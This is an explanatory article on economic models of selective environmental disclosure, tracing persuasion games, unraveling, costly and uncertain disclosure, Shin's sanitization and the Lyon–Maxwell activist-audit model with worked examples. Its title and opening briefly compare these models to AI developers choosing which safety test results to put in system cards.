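# Greenwashing models: what firms disclose when activists may audit them, and what this implies for AI safety claims

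## Selective disclosure and the theory before activists entered it (to 2003)

Greenwashing models are a small family of economic models in which a firm knows good and bad facts about its environmental record and decides which to publish. Everything it publishes is true, but the models vary in how much of the record outsiders see and in what happens to the firm if someone discovers that it published only the good facts. Economists use these models to study whether firms that are punished for half-truths disclose the rest or stop disclosing anything. An AI developer faces a similar choice when it writes a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, because it can list the tests the model passed and leave out the ones it failed.

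The central model comes from *Greenwash* (2011), in which Lyon and Maxwell, two business-school economists, added an auditing activist to a theory that others had developed since about 1980 for salesmen and stock markets. The effect of a threat of punishment depends on how much the firm gains by keeping quiet, and the older theory explains the size of that gain.

### What counts as greenwashing

The everyday meaning of "greenwash" is too broad to model. Lyon and Maxwell complained that Greer and Bruno's 1996 book on greenwash never defines the term, and that the Concise Oxford dictionary defines it as disinformation, which implies deliberate falsehood. Activists usually object to selective disclosure instead. Lyon and Maxwell define greenwashing as publishing favourable information about a firm's environmental or social performance while withholding unfavourable information on the same subject,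 which leaves a better impression than the full record would.

One of their examples is the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which pointed to its advanced wastewater treatment systems as a sign of its environmental progress. Only 3 of its 26 ships had them, and all three sailed in Alaska, where state law set the strictest standards in the industry. The systems were real, but a reader who knew nothing about the other 23 ships would have got the wrong idea of the company.

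To gauge how common this is, Lyon and Maxwell cite Terrachoice, an environmental marketing firm that in 2007 examined the green claims on 1,018 products in large North American stores. Terrachoice found a hidden trade-off in 57% of them, meaning the label advertised one green attribute, such as recycled paper, but omitted others that might matter more, such as the energy or water used to make the paper. The figure is at best a rough guide to greenwashing in the strict sense, because Terrachoice judged labels, and a label cannot show whether the manufacturer knew about the bad attribute when it advertised the good one.

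The definition excludes lying, image advertising and vague claims, such as a "natural" label that commits the maker to nothing. (Terrachoice counted fibbing and vagueness as separate sins.) Lyon and Maxwell mention BP's green flower logo and a General Electric television advertisement that showed scantily clad miners in a coal mine, but they set both aside because their model covers only checkable facts and neither example states one. Lyon has also used "greenwashing" more broadly. The research page *What is greenwashing?* quotes him as applying it to any communication that gives listeners too favourable an impression of how green a company is. That definition would include the logo and the advertisement, but the models can handle only the narrow one.

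The definition is also narrow in that it requires both a success that the firm reports and a failure that it knows about and leaves out. A firm that has only bad news and stays silent is not greenwashing, because it has claimed no credit. Nor is a firm that reports a success but does not know how its other activities turned out.

### Persuasion games

Economists already had a model of selective disclosure, called a persuasion game. One side holds evidence and wants to influence a decision-maker, who wants to know the truth. The informed side can show or hide any piece of evidence but cannot fake it, because the decision-maker can verify whatever it sees. Milgrom's survey *What the Seller Won’t Tell You* (2008) describes sellers who give buyers verifiable information to influence what the buyers do.

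Economists solve such a game by looking for an equilibrium, in which two conditions hold. First, no firm would do better by reporting differently, given how investors interpret each report and how they interpret silence. Second, investors' estimates are right on average, given what firms actually disclose and withhold. Firms can therefore mislead investors in particular cases, but not systematically.

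Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, introduced the name and the standard example. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product of uncertain quality and earns more commission the more he sells. He may be as precise or as vague as he likes, so long as what he reports is true. If he says that the product "meets or exceeds" some standard, the buyer may well infer that it does not exceed the standard by much, since otherwise the salesman would have said so. In another possible outcome, the buyer has resolved to ignore the salesman, and the salesman, knowing this, reports nothing useful. Milgrom had to exclude this outcome, and did so by requiring the buyer to act in his own interest after every possible report, including those he did not expect.

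### Unraveling

In a simple example, a firm's environmental record is worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 to investors, with each value equally likely. The firm knows the value and can prove it at no cost. Investors pay whatever they expect the record to be worth.

Suppose at first that every firm stays silent. Investors value each one at the overall average, 50. This undervalues the firms worth 75 and 100, so they publish. The firms still silent are worth 0, 25 and 50, which average 25, so the firm worth 50 publishes too. That leaves 0 and 25, which average 12.5, so the firm worth 25 also publishes. Investors can then correctly infer that a silent firm is worth 0.

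Economists call this unraveling and usually credit it to Milgrom and to Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. Milgrom wrote that his argument was essentially one Grossman had given in a 1980 working paper. Milgrom's proof uses averages instead of the example's successive rounds. A salesman who can always prove the truth never has to accept less than the truth would earn him. Because the buyer's estimates are right on average, salesmen on average get exactly what the truth would earn them. If none gets less, none can get more, so hiding evidence gains them nothing. This outcome depends on what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", in which the buyer assumes that whatever the salesman holds back is as bad as it could be.

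In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined how much depends on the reader. They qualified the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties, such as the two sides in a courtroom, draws out all the relevant facts. They found that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows which facts are relevant and what each party wants may not need the competition. For a naive or ill-informed decision-maker, competition is not generally enough, though it does better when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

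Firms do withhold information, so some assumption in the unraveling argument must fail in practice. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, lists research showing that companies frequently redact contracts they must file with the American securities regulator, and that managers sometimes refuse to answer questions on conference calls. If unraveling held everywhere, greenwashing would be pointless, because investors would read Royal Caribbean's silence about 23 ships as an admission.

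Milgrom himself pointed to a weak assumption in his proof, that the buyer can verify each fact and also the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested that later work might let the number of facts the salesman has vary in a way the buyer could not check, but he did not develop the idea. He did work out a case in which the buyer can take in only a few of the available observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports his best few and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. A product label with room for only two claims creates a similar situation.

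### When publishing costs something

In Verrecchia's 1983 model, the firm is still fully informed, but publishing has a cost, such as the expense of producing and certifying the figures or the harm from showing them to a competitor. The firm therefore publishes only if its value minus this cost exceeds what investors would pay for it if it stayed silent.

Suppose firms' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and publishing costs 20. Firms worth more than 40 then publish. Silent firms range from 0 to 40, so investors value them at 20. A firm worth exactly 40 gets 20 whether it publishes or not, and a firm worth less does better by staying silent. Unraveling starts from the top, as before, but stops at 40. If the cost rises to 30, the threshold rises to 60, and at a cost of 50 or more no firm publishes. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson 2001) restates the general result that a higher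 fixed cost raises the threshold. Verrecchia later found that more precise information lowers the threshold, because withholding a precise figure damages the firm more. Zhu's *Verrecchia (1983)* connects the model to delays in publishing accounting numbers. If a figure becomes less useful to competitors as it ages, the cost of publishing it falls, and so does the threshold.

Because investors price firms correctly on average, publishing does not raise the average price, and firms lose what they spend on it. In the example where publishing costs 20, the 60% of firms above the cut-off each pay 20, an average of 12 across all firms. Smith notes that a firm would prefer to commit in advance to never publishing, if it could.

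The cost of disclosure can explain why firms withhold facts, but it does less to explain how withholding them misleads investors. Suppose every fact is either a success or a failure, and firms find it worth paying to publish their successes. Investors then infer immediately that any unpublished fact is a failure, so they don't overrate the firm. Selective disclosure can improve a firm's image only if firms sometimes have an innocent reason for not disclosing.

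### When the firm may know nothing

Dye (1985) offered one explanation for why firms withhold information, and Jung and Kwon (1988) developed it. With some probability the manager has no information, and an uninformed manager cannot prove it. A firm can prove what it knows by producing the evidence, but proving that it has no evidence is much harder. Investors therefore can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding bad news or has nothing to report, and its share price has to reflect both possibilities.

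Go back to the five values and let half of all firms be uninformed. An uninformed firm is worth 50 on average. The price of silence depends on which informed firms join the uninformed ones:

| Values that informed firms hide | What silence is then worth | Would any firm change its mind? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50.0 | firms at 0 and 25 would rather hide |
| 0 | 41.7 | a firm at 25 would rather hide |
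| 0 and 25 | 39.3 | no |
| 0, 25 and 50 | 40.6 | a firm at 50 would rather publish |

Only the third pattern is stable. Out of every 100 firms, 70 stay silent: 50 that know nothing and 20 that know they are at 0 or 25. These silent firms are worth (50 × 50 + 20 × 12.5) / 70, or about 39, on average, so firms that know they are at 50 or above publish and those at 0 or 25 never do.

Firms that truly know nothing are worth 50 on average, but investors value them at 39. Their total shortfall exactly equals what the firms with bad news gain, so investors as a group lose nothing. Investors are right to be suspicious of silence, but if they were as suspicious as Milgrom's buyer, they would undervalue the uninformed firms even more. The stable price is the lowest in the table, and Smith, citing Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, notes that in general the equilibrium price of a silent firm is the lowest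 that any disclosure policy could produce.

Firms hide more when ignorance is a more believable reason for silence. If only one firm in ten is uninformed, a silent firm is valued at about 18, so an informed firm worth 25 discloses. If nine in ten are uninformed, a silent firm is valued at about 48, so informed firms worth 0 and 25 both stay silent. But the cut-off never rises above the average value of 50, however common ignorance becomes. In Verrecchia's model it can, as the cut-off of 60 showed, because the expense of disclosure can keep even a firm with good news silent.

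Which of these explanations applies varies from case to case. Smith suggests that Dye's version fits clinical trials, since outsiders do not know when a drug company receives its results. It fits earnings forecasts less well, because it is hard to see how a firm could have no useful information about its own earnings. A more serious problem is that managers often publish bad news voluntarily, and Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma in which models of this kind could not explain how often they do so. The models assume that managers care only about today's share price. Real managers also worry about losing their reputation for candour and being sued for withholding bad news, and the basic theory leaves out both of these penalties for silence.

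Ignorance seems a plausible explanation when a firm doesn't disclose its environmental record. A manufacturer may not have measured emissions at every plant, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it lacks a figure or is withholding an embarrassing one. Lyon and Maxwell expect firms with an environmental management system (internal procedures for tracking environmental impact) to be better informed than others. If they are, ignorance is a less plausible explanation for their silence.

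### Several facts at once

In Dye's model the firm has only one number to disclose, so it cannot tell a half-truth. In Hyun Song Shin's models the firm has several facts and can choose which to disclose.

Jiang (2025) works through Shin's first version, from 1994, in *Module 4*, lecture notes for a course at Duke University. The firm does not know its exact value, but it may know the results of some tests, each of which shows whether the value reaches a certain level. Using the five values above, suppose a firm has learned that its value reaches 50 and falls short of 100, but has no result for 75. It knows that it is worth either 50 or 75. It cannot deny that, but it can publish only that it is worth "at least 50". Shin calls this policy of reporting every passed test and suppressing every failed one "sanitization".

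A reader who understands sanitization values a firm that reports "at least 50" at less than a naive reader does. The naive reader treats 50, 75 and 100 as equally likely and arrives at 75. But a firm worth 75 or 100 might well have seen a better result, which it would have published instead. If firms see each test result half the time, the odds on 50, 75 and 100 are 4 to 2 to 1, and the firm's expected value is about 64. The more often firms see their results, the closer this figure gets to 50, the worst case, which readers assume in the unraveling argument. If firms almost never see them, it approaches 75. So in this model investors discount good news as well as silence, and the size of the discount depends on how much they think the firm knows.

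Lyon and Maxwell built on a later version, Shin (2003), in *Disclosures and Asset Returns*. They added the values of separate activities, where Shin had multiplied them, and cut the number of activities to two, the smallest number that allows a half-truth. Before they add an activist, each activity in their model succeeds with probability r, which everyone knows, and is then worth u to the firm. Otherwise it fails and is worth a smaller amount, d. For each activity, there is a probability θ (theta) that the firm has learned the outcome by the time it reports. The firm can prove any outcome it knows.

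Full disclosure cannot be an equilibrium here. If investors believed that firms always reported everything they knew, they would assume that a firm had no news about an unreported activity and price it at the average, ru + (1 − r)d, which is more than d. A firm with a failure would therefore do better to leave it out. Sanitization is again an equilibrium, in which firms report every success and hide every failure, and investors expect them to. To get this result, Shin also had to specify what investors would think if a firm unexpectedly reported a failure. He assumed that they would take every outcome it had not reported to be a failure too, which rules out the perverse strategy of reporting a failure and hiding a success.

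What should investors then make of an activity that the firm does not mention? The answer comes from Bayes' rule, which here amounts to counting the ways in which silence can arise. Either the firm does not know the outcome, which happens with probability 1 − θ, or it knows of a failure, which happens with probability θ(1 − r). Together these come to 1 − rθ. Successes are found only among the outcomes that the firm does not know, and they make up r(1 − θ) of the total. The chance that an unmentioned activity succeeded, q, is therefore

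q = r(1 − θ) / (1 − rθ).

With r and θ both at 0.5, picture 100 activities. Firms know the outcome of 50, and report the 25 successes and hide the 25 failures. Of the 50 whose outcomes they do not know, 25 succeeded. Investors hear nothing about 75 activities, 25 of which are successes, so q is 1/3. Other values give:

| | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
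| r = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| r = 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

When firms know almost nothing, q is close to r and observers learn almost nothing from silence. As firms come to know almost everything, q falls toward zero and the unraveling result returns. In between, silence counts against the firm, but less than disclosing bad news would.

That gap is the firm's gain from greenwashing. Suppose r and θ are both 0.5, a success is worth 100 and a failure nothing, and a firm knows it has had one of each. If it reports both, investors value it at 100. If it reports only the success, they see a one-in-three chance that the other activity also succeeded, and value it at 133. In general the gain is q(u − d), where q is that chance. Investors are pricing firms that report a single success correctly as a group, because two out of three have disclosed everything they know and are worth 150 on average,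 while the rest are greenwashing and are worth 100. As in Dye's model, the firm with something to hide gains at the expense of one that was merely uninformed. The gain is largest where the public already expects success and doubts that the firm has checked the outcome.

Shin was writing about share prices and did not single out this case. His sanitizing firm hides its failures whether or not it also has a success to report, and Lyon and Maxwell observe that greenwash becomes a problem only when a firm has both a success and a failure. Shin's model implies that a share's later returns vary more after a poor report than after a good one. In the two-activity version, this is because investors know both outcomes when a firm reports two successes but remain unsure of both when it reports none. Shin (2001) had noted in an earlier discussion paper, *Disclosures and asset returns*, that this should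 also make returns tend to reverse direction when investors dislike risk.

In Shin's model, a firm reports 2rθ successes on average, so firms with better prospects publish more. Smith shows that this does not hold in Dye's model when values follow a bell curve. A firm with a higher expected value is then no more likely to publish than any other, because investors' expectations rise by the same amount and the cut-off rises with them. In Shin's model, a firm always reports a success, however widely investors expected it. It has no reason to withhold one, since nobody in the model checks what else the firm knew or penalizes it for leaving something out.

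## The first models with a punishing activist (2003 to 2005)

*A theory of environmental risk disclosure* (Sinclair-Desgagné and Gozlan, 2003) models an activist organisation that can punish a polluting firm for being dangerous, but not for disclosing only part of the truth. In a 2005 draft of Lyon and Maxwell's *Greenwash*, the activist punishes the firm for that partial disclosure.

### A boycott for being dangerous

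In the working-paper version by Sinclair-Desgagné and Gozlan (2001), the firm knows for certain whether its activity is safe or dangerous. Nobody would take its word for this, so it publishes a report and chooses the report's accuracy, which is the chance that someone who studies it reaches the right conclusion. A report with an accuracy of 0.5 is no more informative than a coin toss and costs nothing. More accurate reports cost more, and a perfectly accurate one costs more than the activity could ever earn. Shin's model differs in that the firm chooses which facts to show.

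The activist can approve the activity, boycott it, or pay to study the report before deciding. A boycott leaves both sides with nothing. If the activist approves, the firm earns money even from a dangerous activity, but it earns more from a safe one. The activist gains by approving a safe activity and loses by approving a dangerous one.

If the activist already expects to gain by approving, the firm publishes a report no more informative than a coin toss and is approved. Even a safe firm has no reason to pay for a better report. Sinclair-Desgagné and Gozlan suggest that a government could respond by making disclosure compulsory or by giving the activist some reason to worry.

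A worried activist boycotts a firm unless persuaded that it is safe. Suppose approval is worth 100 to a safe firm and 60 to a dangerous one. The activist will study a report only if its accuracy is at least 0.7, and a report of that quality costs 10. A safe firm that publishes one wins approval seven times in ten, for an average profit of 60. A dangerous firm wins approval three times in ten, for an average profit of 8, which is better than a boycott, so it publishes one too. The safe firm could set itself apart with a report too expensive for a dangerous firm to copy, but it would have to spend 60, the most a dangerous firm could earn, and would keep 40 instead of 60. Both firms therefore publish the report with accuracy 0.7, and the activist has to study it and sometimes misjudges the firm.

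If a dangerous activity earns only 35, perhaps because courts impose damages later, the safe firm can spend 35 on a report and keep 65. The dangerous firm would gain nothing by copying that report. The safe firm therefore publishes it, the dangerous firm publishes nothing useful, and the activist can tell the two apart without investigating either.

Greater accuracy is not always better for society in this model, because somebody has to pay for it. If a government subsidises the activist's analysis, the activist becomes willing to study less accurate reports, and safe firms have less reason to publish very accurate ones. The model therefore implies, oddly, that a government that always wants very accurate reports should tax independent analysis. This holds only if firms cannot publish misleading reports. If they can, and the activist cannot tell an accurate report from an equally detailed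 misleading one, studying a middling report becomes pointless and only the very accurate, expensive report is persuasive.

### Punishing the half-truth

In that model, the activist boycotts a firm because it thinks the activity is probably harmful. A firm with a good reputation can publish almost nothing without consequences. Lyon and Maxwell thought that real campaigners often instead attacked companies that boasted about their environmental record and spared others whose record was worse.

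Their main example is a pair of oil companies. BP often publicised its efforts against global warming, and campaigners denounced it at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg. Exxon was among the loudest sceptics about climate change, yet Lyon and Maxwell say it attracted less attention from activists. They also cite Peloza's 2005 interviews with corporate social responsibility managers. Many feared that promoting their good works would look self-serving, and said they did little or no such promotion.

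The comparison is weaker than it looks, because campaigners targeted Exxon too. Their list of the Johannesburg winners, in CorpWatch's *Greenwash Academy Awards Announced at Earth Summit*, gives BP first place for "Best Greenwash" for its "Beyond Petroleum" rebranding. But it also names Lee Raymond of ExxonMobil "Best Director", for lobbying behind the scenes while pretending to care about the public interest. Exxon was also facing an international boycott by June 2001, according to a 2003 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Greenpeace later obtained a Deutsche Bank note warning that Exxon had acquired a reputation as "environmental enemy number one".

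Campaigners punished Exxon and BP for different things. They boycotted Exxon over its stance on climate policy, which is closer to Sinclair-Desgagné and Gozlan's model. They mocked BP for its claims about itself, which is closer to Lyon and Maxwell's model but still an imperfect fit, because the public didn't need an activist to learn that BP drilled for oil.

### Why the activist needs an audit

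An activist can punish bad performance by waiting to see how things turn out, but Lyon and Maxwell point out that this will not work for greenwashing. In their model, everyone eventually learns how many of the firm's activities failed, but not which failures the firm already knew about when it published its report.

Suppose two firms each report one success and say nothing about a second activity, which later fails. When they wrote their reports, the first firm already had the bad result, while the other had not yet measured how the second activity was doing. Only the first firm greenwashed, even though the two firms' reports and final records are identical.

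The final record gives the activist little evidence of whether a firm that published one success knew about a failure it left out. In the model, a firm that learns about one activity learns nothing about the other. If firms hide the failures they know of, the share of these firms that knew is therefore θ, the probability that a firm has learned a given outcome by the time it reports. At θ = 0.5, an activist who punished all of them would be wrong half the time. This would also frighten honest firms, because they would risk punishment by publishing a success before they knew the rest of their results.

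The activist therefore has to find out what the firm knew at the time, which Lyon and Maxwell call an audit. They use α for the probability that the activist audits a greenwashing firm, finds the hidden failure and succeeds in punishing it, and P for the firm's loss from the punishment, for instance through a consumer boycott. The expected penalty is α times P. Sinclair-Desgagné and Gozlan's activist also examines the firm's report, but only to learn whether the activity is dangerous. The firm in their model always knows whether it is, so the activist doesn't need to find out what the firm knew.

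### The 2005 draft

The draft keeps Shin's setup, in which the firm's value is the product of the values of its two activities. Suppose each success multiplies the firm's value by 4 and each failure leaves it unchanged. The firm is then worth 16 after two successes, 4 after one success and one failure, and 1 after two failures.

Suppose two firms each know of one success and one failure. Both are in industries where firms know half their outcomes when they report, but the public expects 80% of one firm's activities to succeed and 20% of the other's. If investors expect firms to publish successes and hide failures, they will value each possible report as follows.

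| What the firm reports | Firm expected to do well (r = 0.8) | Firm expected to do badly (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both results | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Only the success, before any penalty | 12.0 | 5.3 |
| Nothing | 9.0 | 1.8 |

Without an activist, both firms publish only the success. The threat of punishment pushes each firm toward its next-best choice, which is silence for the firm with good prospects and full disclosure for the firm with poor ones.

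Lyon and Maxwell give two conditions for full disclosure. Writing u for the value of a success and d for that of a failure, as before, the condition that stops a firm from greenwashing works out as

αP ≥ ru(u − d).

The right-hand side is what a firm could gain by hiding its failure if investors trusted it to report everything and so valued the missing activity at the average. In the example, the expected penalty has to reach 2.4 for the firm with poor prospects and 9.6 for the firm with good prospects.

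The firm must also prefer full disclosure to silence, which requires

ud ≥ [qu + (1 − q)d]²,

where q is still the chance that an unmentioned activity succeeded. The penalty does not appear in this condition at all, because the activist leaves silent firms alone. The firm with poor prospects meets it easily, since 4 is more than 1.8. The firm with good prospects fails it, since 4 is less than 9, and no increase in the penalty for greenwashing can change that. Once the expected penalty passes 3, this firm starts to retreat into silence, at first only some of the time. Investors used to hear about its success, and now they hear nothing.

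By the draft's Corollary 3, punishment reduces information in more cases as the penalty grows. In the example, firms expected to succeed 90% of the time publish their successes until the expected penalty passes about 1.9, then start to stay silent. The threshold is 3 for firms at 80% and about 3.6 for firms at 70%.

(Lyon and Maxwell also distinguish "weak" from "strong" auditing. The inequalities that define these terms in the draft seem to have them the wrong way round. Going by the discussion of the figures, strong auditing means the heavier expected penalty.)

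Lyon and Maxwell used this result to advise activists who want more disclosure to target firms that probably have bad results and know it, because those firms are likely to respond to pressure by publishing everything. Attacking a firm with good prospects and patchy information is more likely to silence it. They had doubts about attacking ABB, the engineering group, and Heinz, the food company. They kept the general advice in the 2011 article.

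The advice assumes that the campaigner cares most about how much firms disclose. A campaigner who mainly wanted to stop firms from publicizing only the good part of their record might reasonably attack a respected company anyway, since a company that responded by disclosing nothing would at least stop doing that.

### Fining any withheld failure

The activist punishes a firm only for publishing a success while hiding a failure, so a firm can escape punishment by publishing nothing. In the last part of the draft, Lyon and Maxwell replace the activist with a regulator that requires disclosure and fines a firm for any failure it withholds, even if the firm publishes nothing. They concluded in the March 2006 version that mandatory disclosure could do better than activists, but that the necessary penalties might be too large to be politically acceptable.

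The example shows how large the fines can get. Suppose every firm obeys the rule and reports every failure it knows of. Investors then value an unmentioned activity of the firm with good prospects at its average, 3.4. If that firm now hides its failure and reports its success, it is worth 13.6 instead of 4, so the expected fine must be at least 9.6. A regulator that caught one offender in ten would have to set the fine at 96, six times what the firm would be worth with two successes. The rule also partly undermines itself, because the more fully firms comply, the more a firm can gain by cheating. And the regulator, like the activist, has to prove that the firm knew of the failure.

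If such fines aren't feasible, Lyon and Maxwell thought full disclosure might require a combination of mandatory rules, activist audits and environmental management systems. These systems make ignorance a less believable excuse. Suppose the firm with good prospects is known to learn nine in ten of its outcomes instead of five in ten. If it stays silent, investors now value it at about 3.4, less than the 4 it would get by admitting its failure. A threat against greenwashing then pushes it towards full disclosure. Governments therefore have a reason to encourage environmental management systems even if the systems don't reduce pollution.

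By 2011 Lyon and Maxwell had dropped the regulator from the paper, leaving fines for silence to later theorists.

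## The Lyon–Maxwell model and its equilibria (2011)

In the version published in the *Journal of Economics & Management Strategy*, Lyon and Maxwell also add the values of the firm's two activities instead of multiplying them. Only the difference between a success and a failure then matters, and the algebra becomes simple enough to work out what the firm does for every combination of prospects, knowledge and expected penalty (their Proposition 1).

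### The set-up

The model has three periods. In period 0 nobody knows how either activity will turn out, but everyone knows the odds. As before, an activity succeeds with probability r and is worth u if it does and d if it fails. The stock market values the firm at what it expects the two activities to be worth, 2[ru + (1 − r)d]. (The rest of the business has a fixed value, which the article sets to zero. One sentence there also gives 2r as the expected number of failures. It is the expected number of successes.)

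In period 1, which may last any length of time, the manager learns each outcome with probability θ. He then reports a number of successes and a number of failures, neither larger than the number he can prove. He wants to maximize the share price in period 1, perhaps because his bonus or stock options depend on it. In period 2, everyone learns both outcomes and the share price adjusts, but the manager makes no further decisions.

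The activist investigates whenever a firm reports a success without accounting for its other activity. With probability α it obtains proof of what the manager knew, and it imposes the penalty P only if he knew of a failure. Lyon and Maxwell based this fixed rule on behaviour they thought they had observed. They did not give the activist a goal because economists have no agreed account of what activists want, though they do for firms and politicians.

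The activist therefore investigates some honest firms, namely those that have one success to report and don't yet know about the other activity. It never punishes them, because it punishes only when it has proof.

The article measures the threat by comparing the expected penalty with the most a firm could gain from hiding a failure:

η = αP / (u − d).

Suppose a success is worth 100 more than a failure, a campaign would cost the firm 80, and the activist catches and punishes one greenwashing firm in four. The expected penalty is then 20, so η (eta) is 0.2. In the payoff formula, an exposed firm keeps its favourable valuation and pays P, so P has to include any correction to the share price as well as the damage from, say, a boycott.

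### Why only a mixed record leaves a choice

When the manager writes his report, he is in one of six states. In the table, m is the average value of an activity, ru + (1 − r)d. The last column shows how many firms out of 16 would be in each state when r and θ are both 0.5.

| What the manager knows | Probability | Value of the firm | Firms out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successes | r²θ² | 2u | 1 |
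| One success, other activity unknown | 2rθ(1 − θ) | u + m | 4 |
| One success and one failure | 2r(1 − r)θ² | u + d | 2 |
| Nothing | (1 − θ)² | 2m | 4 |
| One failure, other activity unknown | 2(1 − r)θ(1 − θ) | d + m | 4 |
| Two failures | (1 − r)²θ² | 2d | 1 |

In five of these states the manager's decision is easy. If he knows nothing, he has nothing to report. If he knows of two successes, reporting both gives the firm its highest possible value. If he knows of one success and has no news of the other activity, he reports the success, which raises the price without risk, because an investigation would find nothing. If he knows only of failures, he keeps quiet, since the activist does not punish silence and investors cannot be sure that he has bad news.

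That last step relies on Shin's assumption that investors who saw a firm report only a failure would assume its other activity had failed too. Lyon and Maxwell keep this assumption to stop a firm with one success and one failure from reporting only the failure, but they don't need it for that. Even if investors were certain that the unreported activity had succeeded, the firm would be worth u + d, the same as if it had reported both.

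The assumption matters more for a firm that knows of one failure and nothing else. Suppose r is 0.2 and θ is 0.8, so investors expect the firm to do badly and to know it. They treat a silent firm as almost certain to have two failures. If investors believed a firm that admitted one failure and said it had no news of the other activity, the firm would do better to admit the failure than to stay silent. The assumption rules this out. Shin (2006), in *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift*, acknowledged that his own model similarly allows more complicated equilibria than the one in which firms report every success and hide every failure. He kept to that one because it was simple and intuitive.

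The remaining case is the mixed record, where the firm knows of one success and one failure. It can report both, report only the success, or report nothing, and each of these can be its best choice. Proposition 1 concerns only what the firm does in this state, which has probability 2r(1 − r)θ². That probability is always below one half, and at θ = 0.5 it is at most one in eight.

### What each report is worth

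Measuring value in successes makes the comparisons easier. A firm is then worth 0 with two failures, 1 with one success and one failure, and 2 with two successes. (This subtracts 2d from every value and divides the result by u − d, which does not change which report is best.) In these units, an activity whose outcome nobody knows is worth r, and the expected penalty for greenwashing is η.

A firm that reports both outcomes is worth 1 whatever investors believe, because they can see both outcomes. The value of the other two reports depends on which other firms make them, and therefore on what investors expect a firm with a mixed record to do.

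Suppose investors expect a firm with a mixed record to report both outcomes. Then only firms that know nothing about their other activity report a single success, and investors value them at 1 + r. A firm with a mixed record could copy that report and would be worth 1 + r − η after the penalty. Silent firms know of no outcomes, one failure or two failures. The chance that an unmentioned activity succeeded is q, the quantity r(1 − θ)/(1 − rθ) from Shin's model, so investors value a silent firm at 2q. In the group of 16, nine firms are silent. Four of them are worth 1, four are worth 0.5 and one is worth nothing. Their average value is two-thirds, which matches 2q because q is one-third.

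If investors instead expect a firm with a mixed record to publish only its success, they discount that report to 1 + q, as they do in the model without an activist. Silence is still worth 2q, because the same nine firms are silent.

Finally, investors may expect a firm with a mixed record to say nothing. A report of one success is trustworthy again and worth 1 + r, while the silent group grows to 11 firms worth 8 in total, or 0.73 each. In general, silence is then worth

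S = [2q(1 − rθ)² + 2r(1 − r)θ²] / [(1 − rθ)² + 2r(1 − r)θ²],

which is the average of 2q, for the firms that were silent anyway, and 1, for the firms with mixed records that have joined them.

| What investors expect of a firm with a mixed record | Value if it reports both | Value if it reports only the success | Value if it reports nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reports both | 1 | 1 + r − η | 2q |
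| It reports only the success | 1 | 1 + q − η | 2q |
| It reports nothing | 1 | 1 + r − η | S |

A row of the table gives an equilibrium if the report named on the left has the highest value in that row.

### The thresholds

Full disclosure has to survive two temptations in the top row. The firm must not gain by leaving out its failure, so 1 must be at least 1 + r − η. This gives

r ≤ η.

As in the 2005 draft, the expected penalty must be at least as large as what a firm could gain by hiding its failure from investors who trusted it.

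The firm must also not gain by saying nothing, so 1 must be at least 2q. Investors must therefore think that an unmentioned activity is no more likely than not to have succeeded. Writing out q gives 2r(1 − θ) ≤ 1 − rθ, which simplifies to

r ≤ 1/(2 − θ).

The penalty again does not affect this comparison. The threshold rises from one half for a firm that rarely knows its results in time to one for a firm that almost always does. If η is below one half, any firm with r ≤ η also satisfies this condition.

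In the middle row, publishing only the success must be worth at least as much as reporting both, so q must be at least η. It must also be worth at least as much as silence, so 1 + q − η must be at least 2q, which means that q can be at most 1 − η. Lyon and Maxwell express the two conditions as limits on r:

η/(1 − θ + θη) ≤ r ≤ (1 − η)/(1 − θη).

The same two conditions can be rearranged as η ≤ q ≤ 1 − η. This form does not appear in the article, but it explains the result better. A greenwashing firm gains q by hiding its failure, compared with telling everything. It gains 1 − q by publishing its success, compared with telling nothing, because investors would otherwise have put the chance that the activity had gone well at q. Greenwashing is worthwhile only if both gains are at least as large as the expected penalty, η. Because the gains add up to one, they cannot both be that large when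 the penalty is more than one half.

In the bottom row, silence must be worth at least 1. S is an average of 2q and 1, so it is above 1 exactly when 2q is, and the boundary between silence and full disclosure is again r = 1/(2 − θ). Silence must also be worth at least as much as publishing the success alone, so S must be at least 1 + r − η. After some algebra, the article turns this into

(1 − r)(1 + r²θ²) / [1 − θr(2 − (2 − r)θ)] ≤ η.

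The value of r at which the two sides are equal has no neat formula, so one has to find it numerically.

### An example with a light penalty

Take firms that learn half their outcomes in time (θ = 0.5) and an expected penalty of one-fifth of the most a firm could gain (η = 0.2). The thresholds divide firms with mixed records into five groups:

| Chance that an activity succeeds (r) | What a firm with a mixed record does |
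|---|---|
| below 0.20 | reports both |
| 0.20 to 0.33 | sometimes reports both, sometimes only the success |
| 0.33 to 0.89 | reports only the success |
| 0.89 to about 0.95 | sometimes reports only the success, sometimes nothing |
| above about 0.95 | reports nothing |

When r = 0.1, most activities in the industry fail, so investors would assume that an activity a firm did not mention had probably failed. A firm with one success and one failure therefore gains a lot by reporting the success and loses little by reporting the failure. Reporting both gives it a valuation of 1. Leaving out the failure would raise the valuation to 1.1 but add an expected cost of 0.2, and reporting nothing would leave it at only about 0.1, so the firm reports both.

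At r = 0.6, investors give an unmentioned activity a 43% chance of having succeeded. Publishing the success therefore adds 0.57 to the firm's value, while admitting the failure would subtract 0.43. Both amounts exceed the penalty of 0.2, so the firm reports only the success. It is then worth about 1.23 after the penalty, compared with 1 if it reported both and 0.86 if it reported neither.

At r = 0.97, investors assume that things have gone well unless they hear otherwise. They value a silent firm at about 1.84, even though this one has had one success and one failure. Publishing the success would raise the valuation by only about 0.13, to 1.97, and would risk an investigation. Admitting the failure would lower the valuation to 1. So the firm stays silent and keeps most of the benefit of its reputation.

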